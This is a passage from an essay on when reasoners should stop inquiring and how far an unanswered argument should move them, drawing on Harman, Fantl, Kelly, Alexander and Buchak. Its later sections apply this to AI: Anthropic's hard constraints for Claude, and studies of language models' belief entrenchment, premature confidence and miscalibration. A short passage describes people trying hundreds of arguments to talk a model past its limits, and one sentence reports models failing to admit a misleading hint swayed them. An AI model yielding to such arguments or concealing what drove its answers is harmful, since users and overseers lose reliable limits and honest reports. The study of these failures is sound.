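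Waiting for a refutation isn't always enough, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder problem, in which either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. Someone who starts with the first hypothesis could see only black swans forever and explain each one away as an exception. No finite set of observations would contradict her, and she would never reach the truth. A better rule is to switch whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far are the other colour. So someone who will change her mind only if proven wrong may not be open enough.

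A standard objection is that a guarantee about the long run permits any behaviour in the short run. A person could see a million white swans, guess all the while that a black one exists, and still reach the truth later. Learning theorists reply by adding a second goal of changing one's mind as few times as possible. If this person keeps seeing only white swans, she must eventually switch to "all swans are white", and a black swan could then force her to switch back. The ordinary rule, which is to guess that all swans are white until a black one appears, never needs more than one change. So anyone with both goals who has seen only white swans should either guess that all are white or offer no opinion.

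The theory doesn't guarantee that every question has such a method. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued that some possible structures of the mind would produce exactly the same patterns of ability and disability in patients. If so, no amount of that evidence could tell them apart, however open-minded the researchers were.

### Credences that keep improving

Unlike the swan-watcher, who switches between guesses, an investigator has credences. Garrabrant and colleagues designed an algorithm that sets credences in mathematical statements the way a market sets prices. It shows how an investigator's credences could keep improving through thought without ever becoming final.

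The algorithm's credence in any given statement eventually settles down. Otherwise it might fall below 0.40 and rise above 0.60 infinitely often, and a trader could make at least 20 cents a share on every swing by buying low and selling high. The algorithm's design rules out such unlimited profits.

It also never becomes permanently certain about a statement that its axioms can neither prove nor disprove. If its price for such a statement fell towards zero, a trader could spend 50 cents on a share when the price dropped below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it dropped below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would never risk more than a dollar, but could collect any number of shares, each of which might be worth a dollar. The algorithm can still be certain by mistake for a while. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it would recover even if someone set all its credences to zero on the 23rd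 day, whereas conditionalization would keep an ordinary Bayesian's credences at zero.

As with the swans, nothing signals when it is safe to stop updating. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no computer program can predict, for every provable statement, how long the algorithm will take to come within a chosen distance of certainty and stay there. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given statement is provable, which is known to be impossible.

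This makes the algorithm a good model of an open mind. It is a poor guide to managing one, though, because it doesn't select or prioritize questions and so never has to set one aside to start another.

### Can someone who never settles make plans?

A village can't lay a new pipe if every morning the council reopens the question of who polluted the well. People need some fixed assumptions to make plans. Staffel says that transitional attitudes typically don't guide action, so if every belief were transitional, people would have little to act on.

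But a belief can be terminal and still open to revision. In Staffel's account, terminal attitudes usually don't change unless the person gets new evidence or finds an error in their reasoning. That makes them stable enough for most plans, and a fallibilist can accept all of this.

An agent can also keep a plan while its credences change. Suppose a pipe costs 60 to build. If the factory is responsible, the leak will continue and the pipe will be worth 100. Otherwise it will be worth nothing. The council should start building if its credence that the factory is responsible is above 0.60. After it has spent 40, finishing the pipe costs only another 20, so it should continue as long as its credence stays above 0.20. If new tests lower its credence from 0.90 to 0.40, it would be right to finish the pipe even though it would no longer start the project.

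The objection is stronger when a plan depends on other people's trust. A contractor may not order materials if the council says it might change its mind. The council can deal with this by promising to pay for the work regardless of what it later learns about the factory. The promise limits what the council will do, but its members can still believe whatever the evidence supports.

### Too much doubt is also a mistake

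It is always true that "I might be wrong", but someone who always says so may still be badly calibrated. Suppose an investigator examined 100 wells and reached the correct verdict on 95 of them, but out of modesty gave each verdict a probability of only 60%. Her confidence was 35 points too low, an error as large as claiming 95% and being right 60% of the time.

She would have scored better here by claiming certainty. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, and lower is better. Her modest forecasts score 0.17. If she had said 1 every time, she would have scored 0.05, and if she had said 0.95, slightly lower. The Brier score understates the harm of certainty, because it doesn't count the fact that someone literally certain could not have learned from the five mistakes. But if a village had kept drinking polluted water because she would never go above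 0.60, her modesty would have done serious harm too.

The argument from fallibility therefore supports keeping conclusions revisable and lowering confidence only as far as a person's record and circumstances justify. An investigator who is right 95% of the time can report 95% confidence, sign the recommendation, and note in the file what would make her reopen it, such as a mislabelled vial or a second source of the same chemical upstream.

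## Settle the question and set aside further arguments

When the investigator notes what would make her reopen the file, she also decides that anything less would not. Some philosophers think she can go further and rationally refuse to be moved by an argument against her conclusion, even if she can't answer it. The best-known argument for refusing leads to a conclusion that almost nobody wants to accept.

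### Kripke's dogmatism paradox

The philosopher Gilbert Harman published the following puzzle in 1973 and credited it to Saul Kripke. Suppose the investigator knows that the factory polluted the well.

1. She knows that the factory did it.
2. If the factory did it, any evidence that it didn't supports a false conclusion, and is therefore misleading.
3. So she knows that any such evidence is misleading.
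4. People should disregard evidence that they know is misleading.
5. So she should disregard any evidence that the factory is innocent, whatever it turns out to be.

The first four steps look harmless, but the fifth would let anyone who knows something ignore further evidence about it. "Misleading" here means pointing to a false conclusion, so the laboratory's letter about the mislabelled vials could be accurate in every detail and still be misleading if the factory is guilty.

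Harman's answer is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Jeremy Fantl treats this as the standard solution in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*. On Monday, the investigator knows that any evidence for the factory's innocence would be misleading. On Tuesday, she reads the letter, and her old test results no longer justify her belief. Since she no longer knows that the factory did it, she also no longer knows that the letter is misleading, and the fourth step doesn't apply to it.

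### Avoiding the evidence before it arrives

This deals with letters she has read, but Kripke's puzzle also concerns what she might decide before reading them. On Monday she still has her knowledge, and Harman's answer implies that she could lose it by reading a letter. So it seems she should tell her secretary to return the laboratory's letters unopened.

Philosophers use the word defeater for a consideration that would remove or weaken the justification for a belief. A defeater is misleading if the belief is true. Martin thinks the fear of misleading defeaters can help justify closing a question, but only if other conditions are met. The person's evidence must already justify believing an answer, closing the question must not be morally wrong, and the person must have good reason to think that closing it would serve their goals as well as anything else they could do. A reasonable worry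 about misleading defeaters may supply that reason. An investigator who is merely afraid of being talked out of a hunch doesn't qualify. Even someone with excellent evidence that their lottery ticket will lose usually isn't justified, in Martin's view, in closing the question before the draw.

The worry can be reasonable when an agent expects to overreact to new evidence. Suppose the investigator is at 0.97, a correct verdict is again worth 100, and the laboratory is about to send her a letter. The letter would report a problem with the tests in 5% of cases where the factory is guilty and 60% of cases where it is innocent. If it reports one, her credence should fall to 0.73, and she should still blame the factory. Reading the letter therefore can't hurt her if she responds correctly, because she would reach the same verdict whatever it said. But suppose she knows that she panics at bad news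 and would clear the factory. That would turn a right verdict into a wrong one in 4.85% of cases and a wrong one into a right one in only 1.8%, so reading the letter would lower the expected value of her verdict from 97 to about 94.

Her only reason to avoid the letter is that she expects to overreact to it, as Ulysses expected to with the sirens. Even then, she could ask a calmer colleague to read it.

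### Arguments you can't find anything wrong with

Fantl thinks that people can often still know something after listening to an argument against it. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" when a person has spent time on it, finds every step compelling, and has at most a vague idea of where it might go wrong. On his account, a person is open-minded towards an argument only if they are willing to lose confidence in their view should the argument turn out to be apparently flawless, and he argues that people shouldn't always be willing to do that.

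Sometimes it is easy to accept that a person knows a conclusion is false even though they can't explain away the argument or evidence for it. A trick proof that 1 = 0 may hide a division by zero, and someone who can't find the trick still knows that the conclusion is false. Most people can't say what is wrong with the ancient philosopher Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, but they still know that things move. In another of Fantl's examples, a murderer discovers that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon. He has no idea how they got there, but he remembers the murder and still knows that he did it.

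Fantl extends the point to controversial questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism. Clever people work hard to devise convincing arguments for each side of such questions, so a layperson should expect to meet some that she can't fault. If she knew the answer while fully expecting such arguments to exist, finding one shouldn't surprise her much, and often shouldn't make her lose that knowledge. Fantl sees no conflict with Harman's example, in which someone who knows that Tom stole a book has no particular reason to expect good evidence that he didn't, so such evidence would be surprising.

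Thomas Kelly reaches a similar view by asking what best explains a person's failure to find a flaw in an argument against their belief. The argument may have no flaws, or the person may not be good enough at finding them. When the second explanation is better, Kelly thinks the person should keep their belief. He calls this "an unusually modest variety" of dogmatism, because the person holds firm out of distrust of their own abilities.

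### How far should a convincing argument move a listener?

The answer depends on how often the listener would find such an argument convincing if its conclusion were false. Fantl writes the calculation as

P(M | AF) = P(AF | M) × P(M) / P(AF),

where M means that the argument is misleading and AF that it is apparently flawless to this listener.

Suppose the investigator is 95% confident that the factory is guilty. Its owner hires a consultant, who produces forty pages of groundwater modelling to show that the chemical came from somewhere else. She works through the report for two days and can't find a mistake. She thinks there would be a 90% chance of this if the factory were innocent, but still an 80% chance if it were guilty, because consultants are skilled and she is no hydrologist. The overall chance that she would find no mistake is therefore 0.95 × 0.80 plus 0.05 × 0.90, or 0.805. Her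 new credence in the factory's guilt is 0.80 × 0.95 / 0.805, or 0.944, so the report should lower her confidence by less than one percentage point.

The table shows how the result changes for people who are harder to fool.

| Chance of finding no flaw if the factory is guilty | Credence in guilt after finding no flaw |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.95 |
| 80% | 0.94 |
| 40% | 0.89 |
| 20% | 0.81 |
| 5% | 0.51 |
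| 1% | 0.17 |

A good hydrologist might belong in the fifth row. The same report that should barely affect the investigator should leave the hydrologist undecided.

Small changes can still add up. If the investigator received 25 such reports, each from an independent team with its own line of argument, her credence should fall to about 0.50, but it would do so only if she had recorded each small change. Twenty-five versions of one consultant's report wouldn't have this effect. If she had found an obvious blunder in the first report, her credence should have risen to 0.97, so she can't decide in advance to ignore arguments that succeed.

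Finding a flaw may not mean much either. Fantl points out that people tend to see flaws in arguments they dislike, even sound ones. An investigator who would have "found" a mistake in any report from the owner's consultant learns very little by finding one in this report.

### How easily am I fooled?

The calculation needs an estimate of how often the listener falls for false arguments, which is hard to get from a single argument. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes one way to get it in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously right, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. One traced the story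 of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and another to a lost civilization of the Ice Age. They all seemed to have proved their case, but they couldn't all be right.

Someone who finds ten incompatible theories convincing has been convinced by at least nine false ones. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe archaeology professors. If anyone offers him a brilliant new theory of the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind. He calls this the correct Bayesian response when false arguments are as convincing as true ones, and the first row of the table supports this. He also refuses to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the theory is right, which goes too far because a low credence is still above zero.

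Alexander limits the policy to notoriously deceptive kinds of argument in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. But he thinks most people would benefit from using it more widely, because a swindler or a politician could otherwise argue them into anything.

One objection is that if the investigator can't judge the consultant's hydrology, she shouldn't trust the arguments that convinced her of the factory's guilt either. Fantl replies that people can be competent with one kind of evidence and incompetent with another. She may understand a maintenance log well but be unable to follow differential equations.

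That reply is good if the log records the leak. It is weaker if the log is a small part of the evidence and nearly all the rest is hydrology, because the part she can follow may not be typical of the whole. The advantage Fantl gives to amateurs is also odd. Suppose a hydrologist began with the same 0.95 and the consultant's report lowered her confidence to 0.51. If the investigator learns of this, she can't reasonably stay at 0.94 on the grounds that she understands the report less well. Her ignorance protects her belief only while she doesn't know what competent readers made of the argument. Alexander could hold his view mainly because he had the archaeologists to fall back on.

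### Fixing the action and leaving the belief open

People can settle what they will do and still let their beliefs follow the evidence. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton describes a resolution as an intention that a person forms to stand firm against inclinations they expect to have later. For example, someone might resolve in the morning to work that evening, knowing that by then they will want to do something else.

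Suppose the factory's owner, a charming and clever man, invites the investigator to dinner. She resolves beforehand not to withdraw her report that night, whatever he says. At dinner he makes a point she can't answer, and her credence falls from 0.95 to 0.85. She can admit this to herself, and even to him, and still let the report stand until she has gone through his point in her office.

Holton doesn't think people should keep every resolution. He imagines resolving to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, then finding the thirst far worse than he expected. Persisting would be stubbornness, not strength of will. In a review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Carl Ginet writes that Holton judges a refusal to reconsider by whether it comes from a habit that is reasonable to have in the long run, such as not reconsidering unless new and relevant information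 turns up.

The habit of reconsidering only when new facts arrive suits temptations better than arguments. A smoker learns nothing new about smoking from seeing a cigarette on the table. But an argument can be right without containing any new facts, like the one that connected the groundwater survey with the factory's permit. An investigator with this habit would never have made that connection.

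Ginet suggests another test, which carries over better. When someone makes an ordinary resolution, they already think a later change of mind would be a "shift to error". He contrasts this with a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a person will receive a huge reward on Tuesday if, on Monday, they intend to drink a toxin on Wednesday. By Wednesday they will have the money and no reason to drink. They can see on Monday that changing their mind would be right by then, so they have no grounds for resolving against it. The investigator can apply the test before dinner. She has good reason to think she judges arguments worse with the owner smiling across the table, so a change of mind there would probably be a mistake. She has no such reason to distrust what she thinks at her desk the next morning.

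She may still break her resolution. On Holton's account, a resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to abandon the first. Liberman objects in *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) that temptation can undermine the second as easily as the first. If the owner can argue her out of the report, he can also argue her out of her resolve to leave it alone. She would be safer giving the report to a colleague before dinner and asking them not to return it until morning.

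### Acting without looking further

The philosopher Lara Buchak gives a different reason for not seeking more evidence. On her account, faith in a claim involves willingness to act on it without first looking for further evidence, but doesn't require more confidence than the evidence supports. Her argument that such faith can be rational depends on a theory of risk in which cautious people may reasonably give less weight to uncertain good outcomes.

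Suppose a village council is 0.90 confident that a factory polluted the well. A new pipe would be worth 100 if the factory did it and nothing otherwise, while filters would be worth 50 either way. The council is cautious and multiplies each possible gain by the square of its probability, so it values the pipe at 81 and prefers it to the filters. Somebody now offers a free test that would come back negative 10% of the time if the factory is guilty and 50% of the time if it is innocent. A negative result would lower the council's confidence to 0.64, so it would value the pipe at only 41 and choose the filters.

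Before any testing, a plan to test first and then choose gives the council a 0.95 chance of getting at least 50 and a 0.81 chance of getting the full 100. By the same cautious rule, that plan is worth 0.95² × 50 plus 0.81² × 50, or about 78, while building the pipe straight away is worth 81. The council should turn down the free test, because the result might lead it not to build a pipe that the village needs.

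Good's theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes people weight outcomes by their plain probabilities. A council that did so would value the pipe at 90 now and at 64 after a negative result, so it would build either way and the test would do no harm. Many philosophers think people ought to weigh risks this way, and would count the refusal of free evidence against Buchak's theory. Martin follows Buchak in holding that someone can be justified in closing a question even though doing so wouldn't maximize utility. In any case, the council may refuse the test only before acting. Its credence stays at 0.90, and if someone shows it a negative result anyway, it should lower that credence to 0.64.

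### Fixed limits for an AI system

AI companies face a similar choice, since anyone can put an argument to a chatbot. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* introduced a document that describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its AI model, Claude, and that it uses in training. The legal scholar Yuval Shany observes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that many parts of the document state broad principles rather than clear-cut rules, but that it also includes some "hard constraints". ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* quotes Anthropic as saying that there are some things Claude should never do, and that it explains why because it wants Claude to "understand and ideally agree with" the reasoning.

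The word "ideally" suggests that Anthropic hopes for agreement but doesn't make the limits depend on it. If so, an argument could change Claude's opinion of a constraint without giving Claude permission to violate it. Where the document instead offers principles to weigh, a good argument could properly change what Claude does.

Debating the reasons for a limit is dangerous only if the outcome decides whether the limit holds. Once the investigator's report was locked in her colleague's desk, she could safely discuss it with the owner all evening, because she could no longer change it. The same reasoning answers the ITPro article, which is sceptical and reads the passage as an invitation to debate with Claude.

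The earlier calculation gives some support to this design. A person who wants a model to do something harmful can try hundreds of arguments and keep the one that works best. The arguments a model sees for crossing a line may be persuasive because someone selected them for persuasiveness, so their persuasiveness is weak evidence that they are right. The drawback is that if a constraint is wrong in some unusual case, the model will still follow it. Anthropic also warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution, so we can't tell from the document alone how Claude will respond to a clever argument.

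### The same policy protects mistakes

Fantl's advice, like the rule to stop when you know the answer, is meant only for people who have knowledge, but people who wrongly think they know will follow it too. If Velikovsky's followers took this advice, nobody could talk them out of his theories.

The damage depends on how often people are right to begin with and how easily false arguments fool them. Suppose 100 investigators have each closed a yes-or-no question, and 95 have the right answer. Each then hears an argument for the opposite answer. As before, they can't find a flaw in 90% of the arguments with true conclusions and 80% of those with false ones. If they all switch whenever they can't find a flaw, 76 of the 95 will abandon a right answer and four or five of the others will correct a wrong one. That leaves about 24 of them right, compared with 95 if they all hold firm.

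If false arguments fooled them only 2% of the time, switching would leave nearly 98 of them right, slightly more than holding firm would. The two policies break even when false arguments fool them just under 5% of the time. If only 60 were right at the start and false arguments fooled them 20% of the time, switching would leave 84 right, while holding firm would leave 60. Holding firm is therefore best for people who have a good record on the question but are bad at judging opposing arguments. People with a poor record, or no record at all, benefit much less from it.

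An investigator can't tell from the inside whether she is one of the five, but she can make the policy less harmful if she is. The distrust should come from something other than her dislike of the conclusion, such as having fallen for incompatible theories in the same field. Thomas Kelly thinks the Socratic ideal of following an argument where it leads involves a kind of reasonableness that extends to how a person would have responded in other circumstances. The investigator could ask herself what she would have done with forty pages of equally difficult modelling that blamed the factory. If she would have added it to her file as proof, her own limitations aren't her reason for discounting the consultant's report.

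She should also set aside only what she can't judge. The laboratory's letter makes a simple claim about some vials, which she can check by phone. If the consultant's report mentions in passing that a dry cleaner used to stand next to the well, she can check that too, even if she understands little of the equations.

Somebody else still has to take the argument seriously, though. Alexander admits that people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or Velikovskians, but he thinks they are also the only ones who can find out that something basic is wrong. John Stuart Mill held that we may act on an opinion with confidence only because everyone has been free to disprove it. If every reader sets the consultant's report aside because every other reader has done so, their agreement is no evidence against it. The investigator can reasonably keep her conclusion and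 send the report to a hydrologist with no stake in the case. If the hydrologist can't find anything wrong with it either, the investigator should reopen the file.

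## Does longer reasoning make AI systems more certain than they should be?

In practice, under both the cost-based and knowledge accounts, a reasoner uses its own confidence to decide when to stop, which is safe only if that confidence tracks its accuracy. Suppose an AI model stops thinking once it is 95% confident, and each page of reasoning adds two points to its confidence whatever the page contains. If it starts at 70%, it will stop after 13 pages, and it may still be right only 70% of the time.

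AI systems already use rules of this kind. One common method has a language model write several chains of thought and takes the majority answer. According to *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026), some versions stop writing new chains once the answers so far agree. This saves computation when the model is usually right. But if the model gives the same wrong answer nine times in ten, three chains will agree on that answer 73% of the time, and the system may stop and return it.

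### Predicting a change of mind from the starting point

The martingale property lets researchers look for unearned confidence even when nobody knows the right answers. They check whether a model's current belief predicts its average change of belief. He et al. ran this check on GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4.

The models reasoned about forecasting questions from the prediction websites Metaculus and Polymarket, and about questions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. In a third task, they decided whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. GPT-4o also acted as a judge. It read each chain of thought and assigned a probability to one of the two possible answers after every step.

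The researchers then fitted a straight line to the results,

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + ε,

where b is the belief before a step, Δb is the change, and ε is whatever the line doesn't explain. The Martingale Score is the estimated slope,

M = Σ(bᵢ − b̄)(Δbᵢ − Δb̄) / Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²,

where a bar marks an average. A rational reasoner would score zero, apart from chance. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise compared with low ones. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to update in favour of what one already believed.

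Each model did each task under three conditions: with no special instruction, with an instruction to consider that it might be wrong, and with an instruction to argue only for its existing belief. That makes 54 settings with ordinary chains of thought, and the score was positive in 51 of them. The researchers also ran debates, in which two copies of a model argued opposite sides.

| Task | Mean score, chain of thought | Significantly positive, chain of thought | Significantly positive, debate |
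|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 15 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

These slopes are small, but they apply to a single step of reasoning. With a slope of 0.037 at every step, beliefs that started at 0.30 and 0.70 would move to about 0.21 and 0.79 after ten steps.

The mean for paper review ignores minus signs and falls to 0.057 when they are included. All three negative scores came from paper review under the instruction to argue only for the existing belief, which should have produced the most entrenchment. Models averaged 0.072 when asked to consider that they might be wrong, barely better than the 0.075 they averaged with no instruction.

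Debate seems to have removed entrenchment in forecasting but not in paper review, where all 18 debate scores were positive and averaged 0.143. He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment overall, but that finding wouldn't help someone using a model to review papers.

They also compared entrenchment scores with accuracy. In forecasting with chains of thought, settings with an entrenchment score near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, the result of always answering 50%. Settings with an entrenchment score of about 0.04 did worse than 0.25. The link between entrenchment and inaccuracy remained after they allowed for differences between models, tasks and prompts, but they say they did not demonstrate it within paper review. On average, the reasoning still moved beliefs slightly towards the truth. DeepSeek R1, whose developers trained it to reason at length, was markedly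 less entrenched than the other models. So the study doesn't show that long reasoning is bad for a model's judgment, but it does suggest that something is wrong with how most of these models update.

### What else could produce a positive slope

A model can get a positive score because its first answers were too close to 0.5. Suppose it starts at 0.60 for events that happen 80% of the time and 0.40 for events that happen 20% of the time, then moves to 0.80 and 0.20 after reasoning. The slope is 2, far above anything He and colleagues measured, even though the reasoning made the model perfectly calibrated and improved its Brier score from 0.20 to 0.16.

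Now suppose the events really happen 60% and 40% of the time. The same changes of belief give the same slope, but now they worsen the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.28. The Martingale Score is the same for both models, so telling them apart requires comparing their answers with what happened.

The score also misses some faults. A model that raised every probability by 0.10 would have a slope of zero, because the increase would only affect the intercept, β₀. A model that never updated its probabilities, like the investigator who gave every well 0.70, would also have a slope of zero.

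Noise in the readings pushes the slope the other way. If the judge reads a belief of 0.70 as 0.75, the next reading will probably be lower, and the model will seem to have become less confident. Suppose true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.20 and each reading has an independent error of 0.05. Models whose beliefs never changed would then score about −0.06. The positive scores are therefore stronger evidence of entrenchment, since noise should have hidden some of it.

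The judge could also have created some of the apparent entrenchment. GPT-4o received the whole chain of thought at once, with instructions to rate each step using only that step and the ones before it. If it didn't fully ignore the later steps, its early ratings would shift towards the eventual conclusion. For example, if two beliefs both start at 0.50 and one rises to 0.70 while the other falls to 0.30, a judge influenced by the later steps might record the starting points as 0.54 and 0.46. The higher recorded belief then rises and the lower one falls, which looks like entrenchment even if the reasoner did nothing wrong.

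He et al. compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of two people, on 20 and 18 problems, and found correlations of 0.88 and 0.72. This is good evidence that the ratings are meaningful, but the people did the same task as GPT-4o, so their agreement doesn't rule out that GPT-4o looked ahead to later steps. It would be better to show GPT-4o one step at a time.

### Newer models overreact to new data

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) corrected the Martingale Score for noise and applied it to newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose small batches of chemistry and biology experiments, received the results from existing datasets, and used them to choose the next batch. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each ingredient or setting was to belong to the best combination.

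The slopes were negative at every step. After new results, the models tended to reduce their support for options they had favoured and increase it for options they had doubted. This held whether the prompt gave the real names of the chemicals, replaced them with labels such as "ligand 1", or disguised the task as a choice among things like cars and trees. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to data rather than cling to their earlier beliefs.

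A negative slope is ambiguous in the same way as a positive one. If the models' first guesses were too extreme, good data should have moderated them. That would fit the fact that beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch of results as after later ones, but the slope stayed negative for the later batches too.

The two studies may both be right, because the models in He and colleagues' study received no new data between steps. One possible explanation is that models give too much weight to whatever text is in their context. This would make them hold more firmly to their first view after writing out their own reasoning, and follow results too closely when given a table of them. Akke and colleagues similarly found that the models' choices stayed close to combinations already listed in the prompt. But nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same model the same questions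 with and without data.

### Settling on an answer before the reasoning starts

A model's confidence can also be too high from the first line of its reasoning. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for chains of thought that make no difference to the answer. They cut each chain at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point they had the model answer immediately several times, and recorded how often it gave the same answer as it had after the full chain.

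In some chains this agreement rose gradually, which suggests the reasoning helped produce the answer. In others it was high from the start, a pattern they call premature confidence. They then had another model, o3-mini, break each chain into separate statements and look for flaws such as contradictions, misreadings and unsupported claims. The table gives the average number of flaws per chain for two models with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

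| Test | Premature confidence | Gradual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (everyday common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries and other long puzzles) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

On CSQA, prematurely confident chains had 2.8 times as many flaws as other chains, but on GPQA and MuSR they had only about 10% more. The pattern also holds among correct CSQA answers, so it doesn't come only from the bad reasoning one would expect behind wrong answers. In that group, using a slightly different cutoff for premature confidence, 12.5% of the prematurely confident chains had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others.

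These figures call for caution for two reasons. Gai and colleagues sorted chains by whether agreement tended to rise, so a wavering model's chain that stayed near 40% throughout could fall into the same group as a committed model's chain that stayed at 95%. The flaw-finder may also be too strict. In one example, the model has to pick the idea that a man called James would dislike. It reasons that he would favour option D and then chooses option A. Gai and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but thinking that James would like D is a good reason not to choose it.

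### Rewarding confidence that builds gradually

Gai and colleagues also tried to train models out of the habit. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn high rewards more common. Their method, progressive confidence shaping, adds a bonus that depends on how the model's answers change along the chain. If c₁ to c₆ are the shares of correct answers at six evenly spaced points, the bonus is proportional to

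−0.5c₁ − 0.3c₂ − 0.1c₃ + 0.1c₄ + 0.3c₅ + 0.5c₆.

A reasoning chain whose share of correct answers rises evenly from 0 to 1 earns 0.70 on top of the usual reward for a correct final answer. A chain that is correct at every point, or wrong at every point, earns nothing extra. Here the researchers measured agreement with the correct answer rather than with the model's own conclusion, so the method needs problems with known answers.

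The gains were largest on hard problems. In Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 19.1% to 61.1% on a hard version and from 79.2% to 81.4% on an easy one. On the hard version, the share of reasoning chains with at least one flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. Part of the bonus rewards partial progress on problems the model gets wrong, which has little to do with premature confidence. When the researchers applied the bonus only to correct chains, accuracy on the hard version was still 24 points higher than with ordinary training.

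Gains were smaller on other tests. Three models improved by 2.9 to 5.8 points on science questions. Of 30 competition mathematics problems, a model could solve 13 at least once in 64 attempts, up from 11. Models trained this way were also more likely to admit that a misleading hint had influenced them, though on one test they did so in only 22% of cases, up from 15%.

These results suggest that the method makes models' answers depend more on their reasoning. They don't show that it improves calibration, because the researchers measured accuracy and flaws but not whether the models' final confidence matched how often they were right. A model that builds up confidence gradually can still end up too confident.

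### When early confidence is right

Some questions don't need reasoning. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that might use a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) "reasoning" before it answers that 2 + 3 is 5. They treat this as a failure to judge its own competence. A model that can answer correctly without reasoning should be confident from the first probe onward. The bonus in progressive confidence shaping gives no extra credit for that, but it would give extra credit to a model that began by getting the sum wrong.

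Confidence can rise gradually without violating the martingale property. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.50 each, and reasoning then proves one of them. Its probability for the correct answer rises from 0.50 to 1 whichever answer is proved, but nobody could have said in advance which one it would be. The property rules out a foreseeable rise in the probability of a particular answer, such as the one the model already prefers.

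To find out whether early confidence is premature, researchers could take the questions where a model gives the same answer in 95% of its first probes and count how often that answer is right. Accuracy of about 95% would mean the confidence was justified, even if the explanation the model wrote afterwards was careless, while 60% would mean the model settled too soon. Flaws in the explanation are weaker evidence of premature confidence, because people also give bad arguments for things they know.

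The same check would help interpret another result from Gai and colleagues. Among three models of the same family, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the larger ones settled on their answers earlier, even before any reinforcement learning. Gai and colleagues think larger models are more prone to premature confidence. But larger models also tend to know more, so some of their early confidence may be justified.

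### Does the drift wear off?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, used multiple-choice questions so that they could read a model's probability for each option directly, without a judge. They had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer the same question repeatedly with their earlier answers in view. The probabilities drifted at first, which violates the martingale property, but largely settled after about five answers.

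This is encouraging for anyone worried that a model's beliefs will drift forever, but the belief it settles on can be worse than the one it started with. Llama-3.1-8B answered 78% of the CSQA questions correctly when asked in the ordinary way, while the beliefs it settled on after a long series of answers were correct for only 50%.

Kim and colleagues prevented most of this damage by first collecting five independent answers and putting them in the prompt, which brought accuracy back to 78%. The independent answers seem to work like votes cast before a meeting, when nobody has heard the others' views. They didn't reliably improve calibration, though. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was larger than for a direct answer on CSQA (0.20 versus 0.11) but smaller on a test of general knowledge (0.13 versus 0.25).

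The researchers point out that a coherent model need not be well calibrated. Their models also gave answers with no reasoning in between, so a long chain of thought might not settle in the same way.

### What happens when a model gets more time to think

The most direct test is to vary how much a model may think and see how its confidence changes. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) used 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The scientists who wrote the reports had labelled each statement with low, medium, high or very high confidence. Lacombe and colleagues removed the labels and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to restore them, with thinking budgets from zero to 24,576 tokens.

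As the reasoning budget grew from zero to 384 tokens, the model's overstatement of the scientists' confidence rose from 6% to 21.3%. Its accuracy rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. Overstatement also grew in a second test, on whether various substances cause cancer.

These results come from a single model, Gemini, which was guessing how confident some scientists were. They don't measure its confidence in its own guesses. A person who was very unsure whether the right label was "medium" or "high" could choose "high" and count as overconfident in this study. The results show that more thinking made the model overstate the scientific case, but not that it became too sure of its own conclusions.

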